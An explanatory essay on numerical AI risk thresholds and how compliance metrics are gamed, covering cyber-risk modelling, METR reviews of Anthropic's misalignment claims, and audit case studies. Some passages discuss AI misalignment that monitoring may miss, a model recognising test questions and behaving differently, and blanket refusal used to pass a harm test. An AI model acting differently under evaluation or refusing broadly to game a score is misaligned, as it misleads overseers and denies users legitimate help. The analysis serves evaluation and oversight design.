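A pass mark of 2% limits how often a chatbot helps with fraud, but not how much money people lose as a result. The most ambitious kind of compliance metric limits the harm itself. A regulator sets its risk tolerance by specifying a harm and the highest probability of that harm it will accept.

Older industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that in US aviation the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers the risk that a plant kills a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. In many industries with two such limits, an operator whose risk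 falls between them has to keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, because checking it in flight would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. If an aircraft is lost only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the probability is 1/1,000³, or one in a billion. The result depends on the three failure rates being accurate and the systems failing independently. AI developers lack the long records that aircraft makers have to support both assumptions.

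A risk limit also needs to specify which dangers it covers. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, or about 90 in a million in total. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which permits about the same total risk. Even when the scope is stated, regulators disagree widely about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator that borrowed a figure from elsewhere would still have to explain its choice.

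### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues call a stated limit on risk a risk threshold. An example, with an invented figure, is "Releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in 100,000." A capability threshold is instead an ability that triggers extra safety measures if a model has it, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds and rarely state a risk tolerance.

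Risk depends on a model's capabilities, how many people want to do harm, their access to the model and how well their victims are defended. A company that considers only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, may restrict a model that poses little danger. It may also accept far more risk from hacking than from persuasion without noticing, because it set the two capability thresholds separately and in different terms.

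Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the risk. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. It then models how a capability could lead to the harm, to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on tests of whether a model has reached it. They recommend this indirect method because testers can measure capability more reliably than risk, which is the better thing to limit but very hard to estimate.

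They want the risk estimate to inform decisions without determining them. A company with good reason to distrust the estimate could keep a capability threshold that the estimate implies is too lax. Exceeding a risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests, instead of automatically stopping a release.

Setting the limit in advance also prevents a company from waiting for the estimate and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But the company then has an incentive to adjust uncertain assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking the route to harm into steps and having different assessors estimate each one.

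### A published risk model, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps in this way. The largest group in the team came from SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated the probability of a single step in an attack on a large corporation. The later work covers whole attacks and expresses the risk as expected economic damage per year.

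The team first chose nine scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. In the scenario they studied most closely, a criminal group locks a small company's data and demands payment.

Next they divided each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

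The probability of success has its own stages, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. They assumed that an attack fails if any stage fails, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where s_i is success at stage i and B is the AI system's benchmark result. Small improvements at each stage add up quickly. With five stages at 80% each, an attack succeeds 33% of the time, and with five at 90% it succeeds 59% of the time. (These percentages are only an illustration.) The formula has no place for partial success, a simplification that the team accepted to keep the number of estimates down.

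They then estimated the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents, police and industry data, and a specialist's review. This baseline lets them separate the damage AI adds from the damage criminals were already doing.

To connect the factors to AI, the team reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured a system's ability by the hardest task it can complete. Neither benchmark tests whether a system can deceive people, so the risk model uses scores from technical hacking tasks even for the stages of an attack that depend on deception. Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation. It would make a model of fraud unusable, because fraud consists almost entirely of deception.

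Experts had to estimate how benchmark scores translate into crimes. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part, all working on the small-company scenario. Each answered questions of the form "if criminals had an AI that could do this task, what would this factor be?" They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert gave 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons online and answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the rest the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

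The team combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's estimate of each factor. The simulation then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the damage. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect large losses, and mixing experts would hide this link. The results formed a distribution of possible yearly losses.

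In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. A system able to do every task in both benchmarks raised it further. But the results varied very widely. In the small-company scenario, a few enormous losses raised the human experts' average above the middle half of the results. The simulated experts expected a much smaller increase than the human experts did, in some cases less than a tenth as large.

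Most of that gap came from the estimates of quantities. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

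### The fraud requirement in dollars

A small version of the same calculation works for fraud. Suppose that users send a chatbot 1 million fraud requests a year and that it gives usable help on 2% of them, which leads to 20,000 attempted frauds. If 5% of the attempts succeed and the average loss is $2,000, the yearly loss is

$$20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times \$2{,}000 = \$2 \text{ million}$$

None of these inputs is certain. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure of each of the ranges below.

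| Input | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 | 85% |
| Success rate | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | just under 8% |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $1,000 to $4,000 | just under 8% |

Because the inputs multiply, their uncertainties combine on a logarithmic scale. The attempts could be off by a factor of 10, which is 1 on that scale, and each of the others by a factor of 2, which is 0.30. If the errors are independent and have the usual bell shape on the logarithmic scale, the total could be off by a factor of

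$$10^{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.30^2}} \approx 12$$

in either direction, so the 90% range runs from about $160,000 to $24 million. Nearly all of that comes from the number of attempts. Learning the exact success rate would reduce the factor only from 12 to 11. Learning the number of attempts to within a factor of 2 would reduce it to about 3.3, for a range of $600,000 to $6.6 million. A regulator with money for one more study should therefore spend it on counting fraud requests in the company's logs.

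The skew that Murray and colleagues found appears here too. The central estimate is $2 million, but the average is about $6.4 million because the high outcomes are much larger than the low ones. This chatbot would therefore meet a tolerance of $5 million a year on the central estimate but exceed it on the average. The regulator has to specify which figure the tolerance applies to, or limit the chance of exceeding $5 million, which is about 27% here.

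Working backwards from a tolerable loss gives a reason for the pass mark on the fraud test. If the regulator tolerates a loss of $2 million a year, the central estimates allow the chatbot to help on 2% of requests. Applying the same tolerance to the average loss lowers the pass mark to about 0.6%. At the two ends of the 90% range, it would be 0.16% or 24%. This wide range is a good reason to let a risk threshold inform a pass mark but not dictate it.

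The $2 million also includes frauds that would have happened anyway. If three-quarters of the losses would have occurred with scripts the fraudsters wrote themselves, the chatbot adds only $500,000. Koessler and colleagues think that a limit should usually apply to this added risk, measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include competitors' AI systems. If it does, every company could argue that its chatbot adds nothing because fraudsters would have used another one.

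### The dispute over false precision

Numerical estimates can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Murray and colleagues publish theirs partly so that other experts can find exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks $2 million is too low for the fraud example has to say whether they expect more attempts, more successes or bigger losses, and may then have evidence to offer. It is harder to locate a disagreement with a statement such as "The risk of fraud is acceptable." Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a regulator check whether it tolerates more harm from one danger than from another.

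Critics reply that for many AI risks the inputs are close to guesses. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points to the limited historical evidence, the speed at which models change and the weak link between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. Policymakers may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without being able to estimate how much it will increase attacks across an economy. The paper describes a guide that puts more weight on resilience, which means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to change course. For example, banks could delay large payments to new recipients, which would limit losses from fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the script, and however many attempts there were. A bank would still want a rough estimate of those losses before inconveniencing all its customers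 with delays.

The small-company scenario also shows how false precision arises. The simulated experts varied less than the human ones, but all five were the same language model with different instructions, so their agreement may show only that they resemble one another. Someone who saw only their results would have thought the danger both smaller and better understood. Among the human experts, one gave the same estimate for every task regardless of difficulty, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI makes criminals less effective. Once the simulation averages such answers into a dollar figure, they are no longer visible. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by choosing convenient estimates that the calculation then makes look plausible.

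The two camps disagree less than they appear to, since the people who build these models also say that the totals are unreliable. Comparisons within a model are more reliable. Halving the rate at which the chatbot helps with fraud halves the estimated loss whether there are 2,000 attempts a year or 200,000, so the regulator can estimate the relative effect of a safeguard without knowing the total. Checking the total against a fixed limit is less reliable, because if the estimated number of attempts is off by a factor of ten, so is the estimated loss, which can change whether the chatbot meets the limit.

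The method also requires data on past incidents. Police reports, insurers and victims provide a baseline for fraud and ransomware, though a poor one, but there is no record of AI systems taking control from people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this risk is hard to bound even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce much more dangerous systems. A stated probability of one in 10,000 for such an event would be based mostly on opinion.

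### What happens when someone checks a risk claim in words

For harms like these, companies describe the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the risk doubled or grew tenfold.

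The argument has the same difficulty at a smaller scale. It claims, for example, that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four pieces of evidence support this. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose the odds start out even and each piece of evidence alone would divide them by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four would miss the same kinds of misalignment, together they may be worth little more than one, which leaves a probability close to 25%.

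METR reviewed this part of the report in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

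Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

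So Anthropic and the reviewers accepted the same word for substantially different reasons, which matters when judging the next model. If the risk is low because training produces well-behaved models, a more capable model trained the same way may be safe too. If it is low because the models are too weak to do great harm, that reassurance weakens as they improve. A numerical risk model would have separate inputs for the probability that a model is misaligned and the probability that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Jurkovic and colleagues could then have accepted the total while disputing both inputs, and readers could have seen the disagreement even though the figures might have been little better than guesses.

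Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks AI companies' claims about loss of control are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She proposes that the companies and outside investigators publish more evidence before anyone tries to audit compliance with a standard.

Where a risk report does contain figures, reviewers can be more exact. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report, from February, which argued that AI that automates research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

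The subject came up again in the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

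## How companies and auditors game a metric, and what prevents it

Once a number has consequences, whoever reports it has a reason to change it, and changing the number is often easier than improving the property it measures. For example, a company whose estimate is 1.97 when the threshold is 2 has a strong interest in that 0.03 difference. Changing the number without improving the property is called gaming, and both companies and auditors do it.

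### Goodhart's law in the fraud test

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, explains that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish at least four mechanisms behind the law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

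Regressional failures come from an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the fraud test, part of the gap between score and goal is luck. Suppose that the chatbots on the market help with 3% of fraud requests on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between them. With 200 requests, chance adds an error of about 1.2 points. If a chatbot's measured rate is m, the best guess of its true rate is roughly

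$$\hat{r} = 3\% + \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 1.2^2}\,(m - 3\%)$$

A regulator that selects the chatbots with the best scores tends to select ones that were lucky in the test. If a chatbot scores 1%, the best guess for its true rate is about 2.2%, which is over the 2% limit. This is the easiest of the mechanisms to deal with, because a larger sample reduces the error. With 1,300 requests, the best guess for the same score would be about 1.4%.

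In an extremal failure, optimising the measure pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal went together. Among ordinary chatbots, one that helps with 3% of the requests is probably less useful to criminals than one that helps with 6%. But a developer that forces the rate down to zero may produce a chatbot that won't discuss bank letters at all, even when a customer asks whether one is genuine. Losses from fraud could then rise while the score improves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "strong" when too much optimisation of a measure harms the goal, and "weak" when it is merely useless. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The danger is greatest when very large gaps are not especially rare.

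Causal failures happen when a measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't affect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer does not improve it. For the fraud test, suppose that the companies with the best scores also have large safety teams that prevent most of the losses by closing fraudsters' accounts. Another company could match their scores by training its chatbot to refuse more often, but if it closed no accounts, the fraud would continue.

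In an adversarial failure, someone manipulates the measure, for example by obtaining the 200 requests and training the chatbot to refuse exactly those. The other mechanisms can all affect an honest developer, so a good score followed by heavy fraud losses does not prove that anyone cheated.

### Training on the test

The regulator wants developers to train their chatbots to refuse fraud requests in general. If a developer instead trains its chatbot on the 200 requests in the test, the chatbot may refuse all of them and still help with thousands of others that a fraudster might send.

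Even training a model on questions similar to a test's can raise its score a great deal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a controlled experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same sort of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Access to Arena data was very uneven. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared 29.7%.

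A chatbot trained on a published test will tend to do better on the published questions than on new ones. Suppose that a chatbot helps with 1% of the published fraud requests and 9% of a newly written set. The new requests might be harder, so the tester should run both sets on several other chatbots. If their rates are about one percentage point higher on the new set, while this chatbot's is eight points higher, the most likely explanation is that it was trained on the published set.

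The remedy is to have people outside the company write the requests and to keep them secret. The monthly updates in China's standard are not enough, because developers write the new questions themselves. Testing through the developer's own service also reveals the requests to the developer, so each set is safe to use only once. The regulator can publish the set afterwards so that a developer that failed can check the grading.

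### Passing only under test conditions

In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in about 482,000 cars in the US used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect laboratory tests, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests. On the road, emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had software of this type.

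The European Union had begun work on a road test before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required one for new models as well as the laboratory test. A driver takes the car through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure its emissions. Regulators accepted some loss of precision because the road test is much harder to fake. They set a looser limit to allow for varying road conditions and less exact instruments. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.5 times.

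A chatbot company could cheat as Volkswagen did on emissions tests, with less engineering, by sending traffic from the tester's account to a more cautious version of the model. Chinese companies create test accounts for provincial regulators before release, so they know which accounts the regulators will use, though nothing suggests that they send those accounts to a different version. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on the public leaderboard was the version that customers could use.

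A regulator can check whether a company's chatbot behaves differently during official tests by also testing it through ordinary accounts, opened under names the company does not know. If the chatbot helps with 1% of requests from the official account and 6% from the anonymous ones, the regulator has reason to ask the company for an explanation. This check works if the company deliberately changes the chatbot's behaviour for the official account, but it works less well if the model itself recognises test questions.

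### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer need not alter anything about its system if it can take the test often enough. Take the system with a true rate of 89%, which still reaches the mark of 900 out of 1,000 about one time in six (16.9%). If it may try five times, with fresh questions each time, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.169)^5 \approx 60\%$$

With ten attempts, the chance of getting a certificate is about 84%. The certificate looks the same however many attempts it took, so this method can be detected only from a record of the failed attempts, which the developer has no reason to publish.

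If the regulator requires developers to register every attempt before it starts, it can correct for repeated attempts in several ways. It can pool the results, so that over five attempts the system must give 4,500 acceptable replies to 5,000 questions, which it has only about a 1% chance of doing. It can require a single confirmation test for any system that passes, which would reduce the 60% chance of passing to about 10%. It can also raise the pass mark. For a system at exactly 90%, a mark of 916 keeps the chance of a false pass to 5% on one attempt, but the chance over five attempts is about 22%. A mark of 922 brings the chance over five attempts back to 5%.

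Developers sometimes need to retake a test because they have improved the system. Pooling the results would then be unfair, since the early failures came from an older version. A confirmation test suits this case better because it evaluates only the final version.

A company can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could test models privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were all equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, from luck alone.

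The gain would be larger on the fraud test. A chatbot at twice the 2% limit passes about one time in ten, so a developer who tested 27 such variants would have a 93% chance of at least one passing, if the results were independent.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company may test at once, for example to three. Several of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and that Cohere submitted its own private variants to measure the advantage of doing so.

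### Refusing everything

The easiest way to pass a test of harmful requests is to answer fewer requests of any kind. Suppose that a chatbot helps with 6% of fraud requests and answers every harmless one. Its developer adds a filter that refuses a random share q of everything users send. The rate of help with fraud falls to

$$6\% \times (1 - q)$$

which reaches 2% when q is two-thirds. The chatbot now passes the fraud test although it is no better at recognising fraud, and it turns away two out of three honest customers. The harm score alone gives no sign of this, which is why it needs a paired score on harmless requests.

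| Chatbot | Helps with fraud requests | Refuses harmless requests | Verdict with a 2% limit on help | Verdict with an added 5% limit on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses two-thirds at random | 2% | 67% | Pass | Fail |
| Distinguishes fraud from ordinary business | 1.5% | 4% | Pass | Pass |

China's standard has a pair of this kind, in its separate tests of questions to refuse and questions to answer.

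Testing a chatbot on both harmful and harmless requests works only if the two kinds resemble each other. If the harmless requests are about cooking and geography, a developer can pass both halves of the test with a filter that refuses any message containing "invoice" or "bank". Each fraud request therefore needs a similar harmless one. A request for a fake supplier invoice might be matched with a plumber's request for a real one, and a request for a script for a fraudulent bank call with a question from somebody who has just had a suspicious call. The grader should also check that the replies to harmless requests are useful, because a chatbot could agree to help the plumber and then only explain what an invoice is.

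Customers also provide some protection, because they stop using a chatbot that refuses too much. But they react only to the version they use, which may not be the version the regulator tested, as with the Volkswagens.

### Narrowing what the rule covers

A company can avoid a test by arguing that the rule does not apply to its product. The developer in the fraud example might call its chatbot a "writing assistant", or submit only the English version. The best-documented case is Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

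The law covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor, who calculates how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and must publish a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool. The main metric is

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

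If a tool selects 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, which the city defines as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other factors. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and one could avoid the law by saying that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

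For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up question, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

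The law produces a number for each audited tool, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of employers comply with it. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might have no such tool, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 ineffective, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

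When enforcement is weak, an employer with a poor impact ratio may be better off not publishing it. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. But if the city has a one in 17 chance of noticing a breach, a rough figure suggested by the two reviews, the expected fine is at most about $32,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit over a published ratio can cost far more.

The city could define the law's scope by something an outsider can observe, such as whether the software ranks or rejects candidates, rather than by how much weight recruiters say they give it. It could also require employers that consider themselves exempt to publish a short signed declaration stating which tools they use and why the law does not apply. An employer that published neither an audit nor a declaration would then be in breach, and null compliance would mostly disappear.

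### Audits that meet the law and measure little

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Finding and processing them took hundreds of hours because New York City keeps no public register. Many of the audits followed the law but gave little information about bias.

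Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator, which produces about equal results for every group regardless of how the tool scores real people.

Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left those applicants out. Suppose that the tool in the earlier example assessed 200 men and selected 60, assessed 200 women and selected 48, and also assessed 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women, the selection rate for women lies between

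$$\frac{48}{200 + 40} = 20\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{48 + 40}{200 + 40} \approx 37\%$$

depending on how many of the 40 the tool selected. With the rate for men held at 30%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.22, and the published 0.8 is only one possibility. By this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. If the missing people resemble the known ones, the figure drops to 28%.

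For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells such audits, warned in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect, that this can miss bias elsewhere in the distribution. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

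There are also signs that employers publish selectively. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The larger collection is less flattering, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so plenty of employers do publish awkward results. (An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in that 53%.)

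Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. This would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad report, but they could still commission an audit and never submit it. To prevent that, the auditor would have to send the result directly to the regulator.

### Staying just under a threshold

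A pass mark gives a company no reason to do better than pass. If the limit on help with fraud is 2%, a developer may stop reducing its chatbot's rate at 1.9%, which the rule allows. Developers can also avoid an obligation entirely by staying below the threshold that triggers it, such as an amount of training compute.

Regulators can struggle to distinguish developers who honestly do just enough to pass from those who falsify results, because both report values clustered just inside the limit. Suppose that many developers test their systems on 200 fraud requests, where four helpful replies is a pass and five is a fail. Fourteen developers report exactly four and one reports five. If four and five were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided in favour of four would have a chance of about one in 2,000, so something other than luck explains it. The developers may have trained their systems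 until they just passed, discarded failed runs, or regraded a doubtful fifth reply, and the counts alone don't show which.

An independent measurement can distinguish between these explanations. If a second tester also finds about four helpful replies per system, the developers were aiming at the limit and hitting it. If the second tester's counts range from two to 20, somebody adjusted the reports. Economists used this method on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they also tested a way to stop the adjustments.

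### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then about $480), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

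Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
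- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and their auditors did not know that the colleges would check some of their readings too. For airborne particles, these auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found just 19%. The auditors were therefore making up readings that passed without being good enough to attract attention, rather than recording plants that had aimed carefully at the limit.

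Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors placed 39% of the particle readings in the narrow band, where the colleges found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives, rather than their skill or character, caused the false reports.

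Plants also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the extreme values.

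The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, but many of those plants still exceeded the limit afterwards. Someone who tracked only the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

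Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor with a fixed fee could keep the money and skip the measurements. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, but that comparison was not randomised.

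The regulator's power to punish also mattered. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so an honest report of heavy pollution could have serious consequences. Honest auditing of a voluntary code would probably achieve less.

### Auditors under the White House deadlines

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to dates for specific steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027,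 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed fee | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
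| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The city, which found one problem in 32 audits |
| White House commitments | The AI company | The AI company | Nobody, under the five commitments |

The White House arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat on these points, but it is weaker in one respect. Gujarat's auditors had legal limits to compare their readings with, whereas the AI companies will write their own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditors start. The commitments set no date for finishing an audit and do not require anyone to publish the results. The board committee, which is independent of management, will also read the results, but it will depend on what the auditor reports.

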